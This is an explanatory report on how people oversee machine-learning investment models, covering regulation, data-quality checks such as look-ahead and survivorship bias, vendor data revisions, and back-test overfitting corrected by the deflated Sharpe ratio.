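# Human oversight of AI in investment decisions: what expert checks on data, explanations and stability can and cannot catch

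## Who oversees an investment model, and what the rules ask

Investment firms manage money for pension funds, insurers, charities and private savers. Many now use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past data. One model may forecast which shares will do well, and another may draft the research note that an analyst signs. Anyone who checks, approves, limits or switches off these models is an overseer, whatever their job title.

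A firm needs people to oversee an investment model because the model repeats its mistakes. If it reads the wrong column of a database, it makes the same error on every company it covers each time it runs, whereas an analyst who misreads one company's accounts makes one bad trade.

Surveys give different impressions of how many firms work this way. The consultancy Mercer polled 131 asset managers in February 2026 for its *AI in Operational Due Diligence*. Of these, 55% said they had AI in at least one investment process, and 91% planned to use more within a year. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, ran a larger survey with national regulators in the third quarter of 2025 and got 728 responses, 277 of them from investment managers. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports that 53% of investment firms and investment managers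 were not using AI, even experimentally. Firms described 836 uses, only 54 of them in core investment work such as optimising portfolios, managing their risk or trading by algorithm.

Differences between the samples explain some of the gap. Mercer surveyed managers it already knew, while a third of ESMA's respondents had ten employees or fewer. "AI in an investment process" can also mean software that summarises earnings calls. AI probably helps with research at many firms but picks the shares at relatively few.

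### One decision, from data to trade

A fictional fund with $1 billion serves as an example. Its model ranks 1,000 US shares every evening. The fund buys shares near the top of the ranking and sells short those near the bottom, meaning it sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less. One of the 1,000 companies makes industrial pumps.

After the market closes, the fund's computers collect the day's prices and trading volumes, the latest company accounts and analysts' profit forecasts, most of them from outside vendors. Software matches each number to a company and a date. At this stage, a data engineer can hold back a file that looks wrong or drop the pump maker from the night's run.

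The model then turns the data into a signal, which is a forecast for a security. The fund uses signals to decide what to buy or sell. Tonight the model forecasts that the pump maker's share will beat the average of the 1,000 shares by 0.6% over the next month, which ranks it 35th. People rarely edit a single forecast, but they can exclude the share, or go back to an earlier version of the model if the whole ranking looks odd.

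The next step is portfolio construction. An optimiser, a program that searches for the best trade-off between forecast return, risk and trading cost, raises the pump maker's share of the fund from 0.3% to 0.5%. It works within limits that people set, perhaps months ago, such as no holding above 1% and no large bet on one industry. The portfolio manager can refuse the proposed portfolio, and the risk officer can tighten the limits.

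The change of 0.2% becomes an order to buy $2 million of shares. Software checks the order against a few hard rules on size, price and forbidden securities, and a trader can still cancel it. A broker's program then splits the order into small pieces and buys the shares through the day. Someone can halt the buying halfway, but nobody can undo a finished trade, so to reverse it the fund would have to sell the shares and pay trading costs again.

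An error gets harder to see as it moves along this chain. If the software assigned another company's profits to the pump maker, the engineer who looks at the data would have a fair chance of noticing that profits tripled overnight. But the trader would see an order for $2 million of an ordinary share, well inside every limit, and would have no reason to stop it.

### The fund in numbers

Overseers judge the fund with four basic measures. One is volatility, the standard deviation of returns, usually over a year. The fund's volatility is 10%, so if its returns followed the normal bell curve, its annual return would be within 10 percentage points of its average in about two years out of three.

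The Sharpe ratio sets reward against that risk:

Sharpe ratio = (yearly return − risk-free rate) ÷ yearly volatility

The risk-free rate is what the money would earn in something like US Treasury bills. The fund expects a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 before costs, so it expects to earn 10% a year above that rate. If trading and borrowing shares cost 2% a year, the ratio falls to 0.8.

Over short periods, luck affects returns much more than skill does, because expected return grows in proportion to time and volatility only with its square root. On one trading day, the fund's expected gain is 0.04%, about $400,000, with a standard deviation of 0.63%, or $6.3 million. Assuming again that returns follow a bell curve, a fund that works exactly as designed earns less than Treasury bills on 47% of days, in 39% of months and in about one year in six.

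Drawdown is the fall in a portfolio's value from its last peak. If the fund grows to $1.2 billion and then slips to $1.08 billion, it is in a 10% drawdown. For a steady random walk with average yearly gain μ and volatility σ, the long-run average drawdown is σ² ÷ 2μ. For this fund, counting only the return above the risk-free rate, that is 0.01 ÷ 0.2, or 5%. The fund would be more than 10% below its peak on roughly one day in seven even with nothing wrong. Real markets have more extreme days than the bell curve allows, so these figures, if anything, understate the drawdowns to expect.

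They also rely on the Sharpe ratio of 1.0, which comes from a back-test, a simulation of how the model would have performed on past data. The developers feed the model the data for each past day, let it build the portfolio it would have held, and add up the gains and losses. If the true Sharpe ratio is 0.5, the average drawdown doubles to 10% and the fund falls behind Treasury bills in nearly one year in three. The first few months of live trading would not reliably distinguish a fund with a ratio of 0.5 from one with a ratio of 1.0.

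### Who checks what

Developers test a model first, since they build it. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), their tests include running the model on data it did not learn from and on later periods, comparing different assumptions, and checking the quality of the inputs. Developers know the model's weak points best, but they also have the most reason to hope those weak points don't matter.

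Validators test a model they did not build. The Federal Reserve divides their work into checking whether the design is sound, comparing the model's outputs with what later happened, and monitoring the model once it is in use. At a fund, a validator might rebuild the input data for a sample of past dates, rerun the back-test with separate code, and ask why the signal should predict anything.

The portfolio manager uses the model and checks whether tonight's portfolio makes sense. She may know something that isn't in the data, such as a merger the pump maker announced an hour ago. The Federal Reserve relies on users like her to question a model, particularly when its results are unexpected, so a wrong result that looks normal is likely to go unquestioned.

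A risk officer has the narrower task of judging how much the fund would lose if the forecasts were wrong, and need not decide whether they are right. The officer therefore monitors the size of positions, exposure to single industries, borrowing, and how many days the fund would need to sell its holdings.

Compliance staff check whether the fund follows the law and keeps its promises to clients. Their work covers forbidden securities, record-keeping and advertising, including claims about the AI. A firm that exaggerates its model's abilities to investors has a legal problem even if the model works.

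The board approves the policy and decides who answers for the model, but does not read the code. It should ask what happened the last time a validator objected. Larger firms also have internal auditors. According to the Federal Reserve, their job is to judge whether this checking is rigorous, without repeating the validation.

Many firms can't fill all these posts with separate people. In a company of eight, the developer may also be the portfolio manager, and the validator, who is supposed to be independent, may sit at the next desk and share the same bonus pool.

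### Approving, supervising, reviewing

"Human oversight" can mean that a person approves each decision before it takes effect, supervises a system that acts by itself, or reviews the record afterwards. These arrangements differ greatly in what the person could catch.

Requiring a person to approve every order can involve less checking than it seems to. Suppose the fund's optimiser proposes 200 orders on an ordinary evening. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take six hours and forty minutes, so in practice the approver will look closely at the largest ten and approve the rest with little scrutiny. People who approve a machine's output all day also tend to start accepting it without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), a report by IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, lists the interaction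 between humans and AI among the risks that people in the sector cited most often.

Supervision can handle a large volume of trades because the system trades on its own while a person watches the day's loss, the exposures and the number of orders, and can stop everything. But someone has to choose the alarms in advance. An alarm set for a 2% loss in one day would catch a runaway program but miss an error that costs 0.05% a day. Over a year of 252 trading days, that error would cost 12.6% of the fund, more than the whole expected return.

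Review is meant to catch slow errors like that one. A reviewer compares months of forecasts with outcomes and reads the logs of who changed what. Review can't recover the money already lost, and judging a model on returns alone takes a long time because sound funds often have bad years.

Regulators use a similar scale. In *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026), an episode of IA talks AI, a podcast for British investment managers, IOSCO's Kris Nathanail contrasted a human in control, where nothing happens until a person acts, with a human out of the loop, where the model decides. She did not think markets had quite reached the second state, and said supervisors would still expect a human somewhere in the chain and a way to shut the system down. Firms told ESMA that 5% of their AI uses already have the human out of the loop. The share was 10% among agentic systems, which can run code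 or place trades as well as produce text.

### What the rules ask

US bank supervisors have written one of the fullest official accounts of how to check a financial model. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve issued letter SR 26-2 jointly with the two other federal bank regulators, replacing SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that supplied much of the industry's vocabulary.

The central idea, kept from 2011, is "effective challenge", in which objective experts critically analyse a model and bring about changes to it, from development through to daily use. The Federal Reserve says these experts need the right knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. An organisation chart won't show whether they have that standing. Suppose a validator at the fund discovers that the back-test used company accounts before their publication date. She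 writes a clear memo, but the model goes live anyway. Her challenge was not effective because she had the knowledge and independence but lacked the standing to get the model changed.

The new letter is looser than the old one in places. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, but the agencies now leave the timing to the bank. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before anyone has validated it, if it sets limits or watches the model more closely in the meantime. The guidance is not binding. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

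They also left out generative and agentic AI because they considered it too new and fast-moving. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of such systems. For now, if a large bank owned the fictional fund, SR 26-2 would cover the ranking model but not the language model that drafts its research notes, although the drafting tool is arguably harder to test.

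However, no bank owns the fund. Its manager is an independent investment adviser, and the United States has few AI-specific rules for advisers, so it relies mainly on their general duties. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser owes clients a duty of care, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained in a 2019 interpretation. An adviser must give advice in the client's best interest, seek good execution of trades and keep monitoring. It must also investigate enough to avoid basing its advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information, which comes close to a duty to check a model's inputs. The SEC enforces the duty, and in 2025 it penalised the hedge-fund manager Two Sigma over model weaknesses that staff had spotted years before the firm dealt with them.

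To meet this duty, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global Asset Management Review* (2025) advises managers whose AI informs investment decisions to record the data inputs, the main parameters or prompts, any back-testing or validation, and the human reason for the final choice. The last item suits an analyst who reads a model's suggestion and then decides, but it suits the fund poorly because, on most evenings, the only human reason for buying the pump maker is that someone approved the model that chose it.

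The main international text is IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026), published on 25 May. It covers every type of AI, from older machine learning to agents, so it does not have the gap found in SR 26-2. IOSCO's members regulate nearly all the world's capital markets, but the toolkit is not binding on them. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, one layer sets out areas of risk, another gives supervisors sample questions on governance, outside suppliers, disclosure and record-keeping, and the last offers indicators for tracking how firms use AI. XBRL International's *IOSCO publishes supervisory toolkit for AI regulation* (2026) highlights three practical measures: an inventory of AI systems, logs of their outputs, and a plan for carrying on when a system fails.

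Nathanail said that an asset manager cannot hand its responsibility to a model or to the company that sold it, and that directors need enough training to understand what their staff show them. Supervisors mostly see a firm's AI through examinations and regular reports, and only a few told IOSCO that they monitor anything in real time. They therefore almost always review a firm's AI after the trades have been made.

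The European Union's AI Act almost certainly doesn't apply its heavy obligations, which include human oversight, to a fund's stock-picking model. It reserves them for "high-risk" systems, which are AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, and uses on a fixed list. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the financial uses on that list are assessing creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive, leaves out systems that assess only companies, and does not count buying stocks and securities as an essential private service. ESMA also found no apparent high-risk uses in its survey. A fund's software for screening job applicants, however, would be on the list.

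In the Commission's reading, a system's classification depends only on its purpose, so adding a human would not change it. The guidelines are a draft, and their wording may change before the obligations for listed uses begin. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a July amendment moved that start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Older European law already requires some oversight. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. ESMA has also told investment firms that their management bodies remain responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them (FX News Group, *ESMA issues guidance to firms using AI in investment services*).

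Britain has chosen not to write an AI rulebook for finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on existing rules, above all the Senior Managers Regime, under which named executives answer personally for their parts of the business. The Mills Review of July 2026, on AI in retail finance, endorsed that approach. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the Review wants firms to move from validation at a single date to continuous monitoring to prove good outcomes as systems become more autonomous. The Review covers retail customers, so it affects funds for professional investors only indirectly. The FCA's March 2026 report on its priorities for asset managers and similar firms is more directly relevant to those funds. According to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*, the FCA expects clear governance, oversight and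 risk management, and warns about dependence on the same few suppliers. A guide to good and poor practice was due by the end of 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*.

Singapore has gone further than either. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and the controls over a system's whole life cycle take effect a year later. A Singapore office of the fund would have to apply the guidelines to both its ranking model and its drafting tool.

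A manager's clients may press it harder than any of these authorities. Before a pension fund hands over money, it or its consultant carries out operational due diligence, an inspection of how the manager runs its business. Mercer's inspectors now ask who is accountable for a manager's AI, how the firm tests and validates its models, what happens when a system fails, and whether the firm knows which AI its suppliers depend on. A manager can depart from SR 26-2 without official criticism, but it may not get the pension fund's money if it can't answer Mercer's questions.

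## Checking the data

The data engineer sees the night's files before anyone else at the fund, when an error can do no more than delay a run. The engineer first checks whether the fund is allowed to use each file and whether all of it has arrived. The last check, which is much harder, is whether the file's history matches what investors knew on each past date.

### Permission, gaps and stale numbers

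The first check is on the data's source and licence, because a fund that trains a model on data it has no right to use may have to discard the model. This problem seldom arises with exchange prices but often does with alternative data, which come from outside company filings and other traditional sources and include card payments, satellite images and website visits. In *AI's Integration Into Alternative Data Fuels New Opportunities And Challenges*, the latest survey of private fund managers by the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler, 90% of respondents said they used alternative data, up from 67% a year before. They also reported tighter licences, particularly on using data to train models.

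An overseer has to ask how the vendor collects the data, whether the people in the data agreed to this use, and whether the data could contain inside information. Software can't answer these questions, and the supply can stop suddenly if the answers are bad. Business Insider reported that privacy concerns and Congressional inquiries had temporarily or permanently shut down Yodlee's card-transaction data and Jumpshot, which sold records of people's web browsing.

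Completeness is easier to check. The fund expects a price for each of its 1,000 shares, so a program counts the rows. If only 990 arrive, someone should look at which ten are missing before deciding that 1% doesn't matter, because ten scattered gaps do less harm than ten missing banks, which leave the model without data on an industry. The row count also won't catch a missing profit figure that software has replaced with zero, which makes a healthy company look as if it earned nothing.

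A file can also arrive complete and on time but contain yesterday's numbers. On a normal day only a few of the fund's shares close at exactly the previous day's price, so if 400 do, the feed has probably frozen. The same test would be useless for analysts' profit forecasts, which often stay the same for weeks. An old forecast may mean that the analyst still believes it or that she has left the firm, so someone who knows how analysts work has to decide when a forecast is too old to use.

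### Units, identities and a share split

If a vendor switches a column from thousands of dollars to millions, every profit figure shrinks by a factor of 1,000, and even the crudest test will catch it. But a switch from dollars to euros changes the figures by perhaps 10% or 15%, which looks like an ordinary quarterly change.

Errors in matching numbers to companies are harder to notice. One company can have several ISINs, the 12-character codes that identify securities, and exchanges reuse the ticker symbols of dead companies. Dates can also be mismatched, as Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) describe in *Is History Repeating Itself?* The accounts database Compustat names a financial year after the calendar year that contains most of its months. Refinitiv, which scores companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, names it after the year in which it ends. If a company's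 year ends on 31 March, "2020" means the year to March 2020 at Refinitiv and the year to March 2021 at Compustat. A programmer who joins the two files on "2020" pairs the company's ESG score with accounts from a year later, and no test fails because every row has a match.

Corporate actions are events such as splits, mergers and special dividends that change what one share represents. Suppose the pump maker's share closes at $80 and the company splits it two for one before the next day's opening. Each holder now has twice as many shares, worth about $40 each, and nobody has gained or lost. A program that compares the raw prices calculates a 50% loss. If the model favours shares that have risen lately, as many do, the pump maker drops to the bottom of the ranking and the fund sells it, or even sells it short.

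The fund's loss alarm wouldn't catch the error, because halving the value of a 0.5% holding lowers the fund's value by only 0.25%, less than it moves on many ordinary days. Dividing every earlier price by two and doubling every earlier trading volume corrects the data and makes Tuesday's return zero. A program can find most missed splits by looking for returns close to −50%, −67% or −75% and checking them against a list of splits from another source.

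A partial correction is harder to find. Before the split, the pump maker earned $4 a share, so its $80 price was 20 times earnings. If the price vendor adjusts for the split and the accounts vendor doesn't, the software divides $40 by $4 and gets ten. Plenty of companies trade at ten times earnings, so the number looks ordinary, and the model rates the share as a bargain.

Correctly adjusted prices can also mislead a back-test. A share that traded at $80 in 2015 and has since split ten for one appears in today's adjusted data at $8. A rule that buys shares below $10 would pick it in 2015, although no investor saw that price at the time. Companies usually split their shares after a strong rise, so the rule would in effect be choosing shares that later rose.

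### Odd values and second opinions

Deleting outliers is usually wrong, because some of them are the most important days in the file. In a study of Indian shares, *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, Ranse (2026) flagged any price more than ten standard deviations from its 30-day average but kept it, since it might reflect a real corporate action or a company in distress. Hesitating over a real market move also costs money. Panellists at a New York industry conference said a firm must know immediately whether a strange number is a real move or a data failure, according to A-Team Insight's *Alt Data's New Competitive Edge*.

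An overseer should also check that an outlier test can flag an extreme price. If the 30 days used to calculate the average and standard deviation include the day under test, an extreme price shifts the average and inflates the standard deviation. No price can then lie more than about 5.3 standard deviations from the average, so a threshold of ten never triggers.

A second vendor helps to settle doubtful cases. For closing prices, two vendors should agree to the cent, and a program can compare all 1,000 shares and list the exceptions. Agreement means less if both vendors get their numbers from the same source. Lorn Davis of Facteus, a card-data vendor, argued in the webinar *Navigating Consolidation in the Transaction Data Landscape* that a panel drawn from 20 or 50 banks still has a single source if one company processes all of it. Facteus has a commercial interest in this argument because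 it sells a panel with many suppliers, but the argument seems right.

Comparing sources is a poor way to check numbers that involve judgement. As Berg and colleagues note, the main ESG raters disagree widely about the same companies, so when two of them differ, it is hard to tell which has made a mistake.

### What investors knew on the day

The checks so far apply to tonight's file, but the model was also trained and back-tested on years of old files. The main danger with those is look-ahead bias, the error of using information in a back-test that was not available at the time.

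Suppose the pump maker's quarter ends on 31 March and it files its accounts on 10 May. Many databases store the profit figure under 31 March, so a back-test that takes that date literally can use the figure 40 days before any investor could. If profit was unexpectedly high and the share price jumped after the filing, the back-test would buy in April and count the gain as skill. With the same delay every quarter, it would have access to unpublished accounts for 160 days a year for each of the 1,000 companies.

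The usual fix is to assume a delay. *Stochastic Discount Factors with Cross-Asset Spillovers* (2026), a study of US shares from 1963 to 2023, treats accounts as public four months after the quarter ends. For the pump maker that means 31 July, 82 days after the real filing. This is safe for nearly all companies, but it makes the back-test react later than a real investor would have. Actual filing dates are better if the fund can get them, though a filing at 5 p.m. should still not affect a trade at 4 p.m. the same day.

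No delay deals with corrections. If the pump maker reported a profit of $50 million in May and restated it as $42 million in November, many databases keep only the $42 million. A back-test of June then uses a number that appeared in November. Point-in-time data avoid this by storing both figures, each with the date on which investors could first see it. A validator can test a database that claims to do so by picking 20 companies and past dates at random and comparing the stored numbers with the original filings. (If a language model is part of the process, it may also remember the future from its training text, which no date stamp will fix.)

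### Companies missing from the past

A back-test on today's list of 1,000 shares leaves out companies that went bankrupt, shrank or were bought. This error is called survivorship bias. Ranse measured it using the Indian stock exchange's daily files from 2016 to 2025, which include shares that later disappeared. He compared two portfolios with equal amounts in every share. One held the 252 members of a small-company index in September 2025, and the other held all 1,437 companies that had ever been members. The survivors returned 26.17% a year against 21.23% for the full group, and their Sharpe ratio was 1.160 against 1.063.

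Only about 16% of the 1,437 companies had left the exchange. Another 33% had grown too big for the index and 33% had become too small, so a search for bankruptcies alone would have missed most of the difference between the lists. These figures are rough because the exchange doesn't publish past membership. Ranse inferred it from the value of trading in each share and estimates that he was right 85–90% of the time. The larger portfolio also contains some hindsight, because it holds companies before they joined the index.

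The fund both buys shares and sells them short, so the bias could go either way. Leaving failed companies out of the back-test removes some disastrous purchases, but also some of the best short sales. This will make a model that tends to buy cheap, troubled companies look better than it is, and may make one that bets against them look worse.

Complete lists of shares cost money, and researchers often do without them. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), a test of trading strategies devised by language models, uses a current list plus eight shares that drop out midway. The paper acknowledges that this makes the strategies look better than they are, but it still finds no advantage, which makes its negative result more convincing. A validator should be much less willing to accept the same shortcut when the result is positive.

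### Histories that vendors rewrite

A vendor can change its historical data in two ways. It may backfill, adding earlier years all at once when it begins to cover a company. If it started covering the pump maker in 2023 because the pump maker had grown large, the company's 2015 figures are in the data only because of that later growth. The vendor may also revise numbers it has already published.

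The classic evidence of revision comes from analysts' recommendations to buy, hold or sell shares. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven downloads of the I/B/E/S database from 2000 to 2007. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records had changed from one download to another, even for periods that both covered, where nothing should have changed. The 2003 download, for instance, had 332,145 records, and a download from a year later showed 57,770 changes. The vendor had changed the recommendation in 2,411 records, deleted 3,965, added 33,335 and removed the analyst's name from 18,059.

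Bold recommendations, far from what other analysts were saying, were more likely to change, and these would matter most to a trading model. Ljungqvist and colleagues calculated what happened to share prices in the three days around an upgrade. The average gain was 2.30% in the 2004 download and 3.02% in the corrected 2007 version, so the bad data understated the signal. But a strategy of following changes in analysts' average opinion looked better before 2001 in the 2003 to 2005 downloads than it had in the 2002 download, and the improvement disappeared in the 2007 version. The vendor, Thomson Financial, attributed most of the changes to mistakes in handling the data, and made some others because brokers had asked it to redo their old rating scales.

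More than a decade later, Berg and colleagues found something similar in ESG scores from Refinitiv, a successor of the same company. They downloaded the scores for 2011 to 2017 in September 2018 and again in September 2020. In between, Refinitiv had announced a new method and applied it to past scores. Among other changes, the new method gave companies zero instead of 0.5 for items they did not report. The median score fell by 18%. Only 70% of the company-years in the top tenth in one version were also in the top tenth in the other.

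The rewriting created a trading signal. In the original data, companies with higher environmental and social scores did not earn higher returns afterwards (the t-statistic, which researchers usually want above about 2, was 0.06). In the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher went with an extra 0.94 percentage points of return a year (t-statistic 2.43). An investor who back-tested the rewritten scores would have found a profit that trading on the original scores would not have produced. For the overall ESG score, which adds governance, the gap between the versions was much smaller.

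Berg and colleagues suspect that incentives played a part, since investors pay for the scores and prefer ones that predict returns. When the scores were rewritten, companies whose shares had done well in a given year tended to get better environmental and social scores for that year. This pattern can't establish a motive, but an overseer can reject the back-test without knowing why the scores changed.

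The revisions also continued unannounced. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed, though only 6% of companies had a change in any of the underlying facts. The score changes were small, and the top and bottom groups stayed at least 98% the same, but small changes accumulate. In January 2021 Refinitiv began selling a point-in-time history as an extra subscription.

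Every version of these databases would pass the ordinary tests, because each was complete and its scores lay between 0 and 100. To catch rewritten scores, the fund has to save every file as it arrives, download the same past period again, say once a quarter, and compare the two. A program can count the differences, but it is more revealing to check whether the companies whose old scores improved were the ones whose shares had already risen. A fund that bought the data last month has no earlier copies, so it has to ask the vendor for the original versions or distrust the history from before its purchase.

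### What programs catch and what they cost

Programs are good at finding missing rows, frozen prices, wrong units and missed stock splits, because someone can write down in advance what a correct file looks like. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that tools mostly automate the detection of problems, while people still choose the settings, investigate and decide what to do. There is little evidence on how well the tools work. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or an approach, 45 offer no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate it in live use.

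Stricter tests catch more small errors but raise more false alarms, and a vendor's demonstration may not show this trade-off. Suppose the fund takes in 50 numbers for each of 1,000 companies every night, and its tests wrongly flag one good number in 1,000. That gives 50 false alarms a night. At three minutes each, checking them takes two and a half hours before the model can run.

Managers seem to know that they have a problem with their data. A-Team Insight's *Rush to Build AI into Risk Models Creating Dangerous Capability 'Gaps'* reports on a survey of 178 senior investment leaders, commissioned by the software company Clearwater Analytics. Nearly all were confident in the AI technology, but little more than half were confident in the data that would feed it. Clearwater profits from such worries, so the gap between the two answers matters more than the exact share.

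### Card spending and web traffic

People who know how the data are produced matter most with alternative data, where vendors often sell estimates. Card spending, for example, can be checked against official statistics. In *Measuring Consumption with Credit Card Data*, Aladangady, Duque Gabriel and Wix (2026) used credit card reports that large banks must send to the Federal Reserve. For the 13 banks that reported throughout, they compared growth in spending per active card with official consumption, leaving out items people rarely put on a card, such as rent, health care and cars. Card spending explained 92% of the monthly variation.

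Investors can't buy the Federal Reserve's data. Commercial alternatives did worse over the periods for which each was available. Verisk's card data explained 84%, Numerator's shopper panel 56% and Fiserv's payment data 41%. The comparison is slightly unfair to Fiserv, which records where shops are rather than where shoppers live, so its data resemble retail sales more than household consumption.

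The members of any panel change, and this can look like a change in spending. If a panel is drawn equally from two banks, and customers of one spend $60 a month at a retailer while customers of the other spend $40, the average is $50. If the second bank then withdraws half its customers, the average rises to $53.33. The retailer appears to have grown by 6.7%, though no customer has spent more. The file still has plenty of cards and no strange values. Real panels do shrink like this. Neary's *10 data products that may not survive 2022* records that Yodlee lost a Canadian panel of 400,000 in October 2021 and that a disruption hit its older panel the next July.

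Following only the cards that stay in the panel, the obvious remedy for turnover, may make the data worse. When Aladangady and colleagues separated continuing cards from cards that entered or left, spending on the continuing cards was flat or falling in most periods. Much of the match with official consumption came from the turnover. Banks also differed noticeably from one another in 2016–2017 and around 2022, so a fund whose panel comes from one bank may get a misleading picture.

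Who is in a dataset depends on how it defines a member. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), which studies the browsing of US households, counts 45,386 households if each must make at least four website visits every month, 50,208 if the minimum is one visit, and 30,377 if it is 50. If a vendor changed its minimum, its customers would see a different population under the same column heading.

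Another weakness of web traffic estimates is that vendors smooth them. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) examines Similarweb's daily counts of clicks from search engines to 7,791 busy websites. Google had a worldwide disruption on 1 May 2024 and Bing was down for hours on 23 May, but neither event showed clearly in the counts.

They describe the smoothing with a simple formula:

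reported traffic = (1 − λ) × true traffic + λ × traffic predicted from the past

Here λ is the weight the vendor gives to its prediction. If λ is 0.6 and an online shop suddenly loses half its visitors, the report shows a fall of 20%. Vendors may also borrow information from related series, so when Google fails, the estimate for Bing could fall too, though Bing's true traffic probably rose. The vendors keep their models secret, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan can't say how much of this happens, and their evidence comes from only two outages. But funds buy web traffic data mainly to see sudden changes before other investors do, and smoothing hides those changes. The estimates are probably good enough for comparing the size of two shops.

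Accurate data can also stop being useful, perhaps because too many funds buy them. Neudata (2026), which advises data buyers and sellers, estimates that a typical alternative dataset had about 20 investment clients in 2025, down from 25 the year before, and takes this as a sign that most datasets are not getting more crowded. But client counts may understate crowding. Panellists at the New York conference said that several vendors now offer similar card and web coverage, so funds with different suppliers may be trading on much the same information.

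The link between data and what they are meant to measure can also weaken. For each year, Aladangady and colleagues tested whether states with faster growth in card spending also had faster growth in consumption. In 2018, an extra percentage point of card growth went with 0.63 points of extra consumption growth. In 2019 the link was about zero. It was slightly above one in the pandemic years 2020 and 2021, and between 0.19 and 0.25 from 2022 to 2024. Part of the decline may come from smaller differences between states or from flaws in the official state figures. The data came from the same 13 banks throughout and the definition of spending never changed, so a nightly check of the incoming file would have found nothing wrong. To notice the decline, a validator would have had to repeat the comparison with official consumption every year.

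## Judging whether a back-test can be believed

A back-test can show a profit that isn't real even when every number in the database is correct. The fund's developers will have tried many versions of the model, changing the inputs, the length of the training period or how often the fund trades. They show the validator the version with the best record, and part of any best record is luck. To judge how much of it is luck, she has to know how many versions they tried.

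### The best of a hundred worthless models

Suppose the developers tried 100 variants on five years of data and none has any skill, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Their measured yearly ratios will still vary, with a standard error of 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, which for five years is 0.447. About two-thirds of the variants will score between −0.447 and 0.447, and a few will score much further from zero. The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean, and 2.51 × 0.447 = 1.12. The best of these worthless variants therefore tends to look slightly better than the fund's model, which has an expected ratio of 1.0.

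A single worthless variant, chosen in advance, would beat 1.0 only 1.3% of the time. With 100 of them, the chance that at least one does so is 72%. More history helps, but slowly:

| Worthless variants tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 5 years of data | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.03 | 0.72 |

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013) showed in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that luck alone can produce a good back-test if developers try enough variants on a short history. With five years of data, the best of 45 independent variants is expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 by luck alone. With two years, seven variants are enough. Developers can test that many without noticing, since a model with seven on-off settings has 128 variants.

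They also searched for a trading rule in 1,000 days of random prices. The rule could enter on any of 22 days of the month, hold for up to 20 days, exit at various loss limits, and either buy or sell short, giving 8,800 combinations. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the other 8,799 gave a probability below 1% that the true ratio was negative, although the prices contained no real pattern.

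### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, gave validators a formula for correcting a record for the search behind it. The validator first calculates a hurdle, the best ratio to expect from luck:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − c) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + c × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

N is the number of independent variants tried and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, so Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The constants are c ≈ 0.577 and e ≈ 2.718. The part in square brackets approximates the expected best of N draws. For 100 variants it gives 2.53, close to the exact 2.51.

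She then compares the observed ratio, SR, with the hurdle:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − S × SR + (K − 1)/4 × SR²)]

T is the number of returns in the record, S their skewness and K their kurtosis. Skewness is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and rises with the number of extreme days. The Sharpe ratios must use the same time interval as the returns, so daily returns need daily ratios.

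Each input corrects for a different source of false confidence. N raises the hurdle as the search gets longer. V raises it when the variants' results differ widely, because a wide spread leaves more room for a lucky outlier. T gives more weight to a long record, while S and K reduce confidence in a record that hides occasional large losses. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns and a yearly ratio of 1.59. If the returns followed a bell curve, the confidence that the true ratio was above zero would be 98.2%. With the fund's actual skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2, it was 91.3%.

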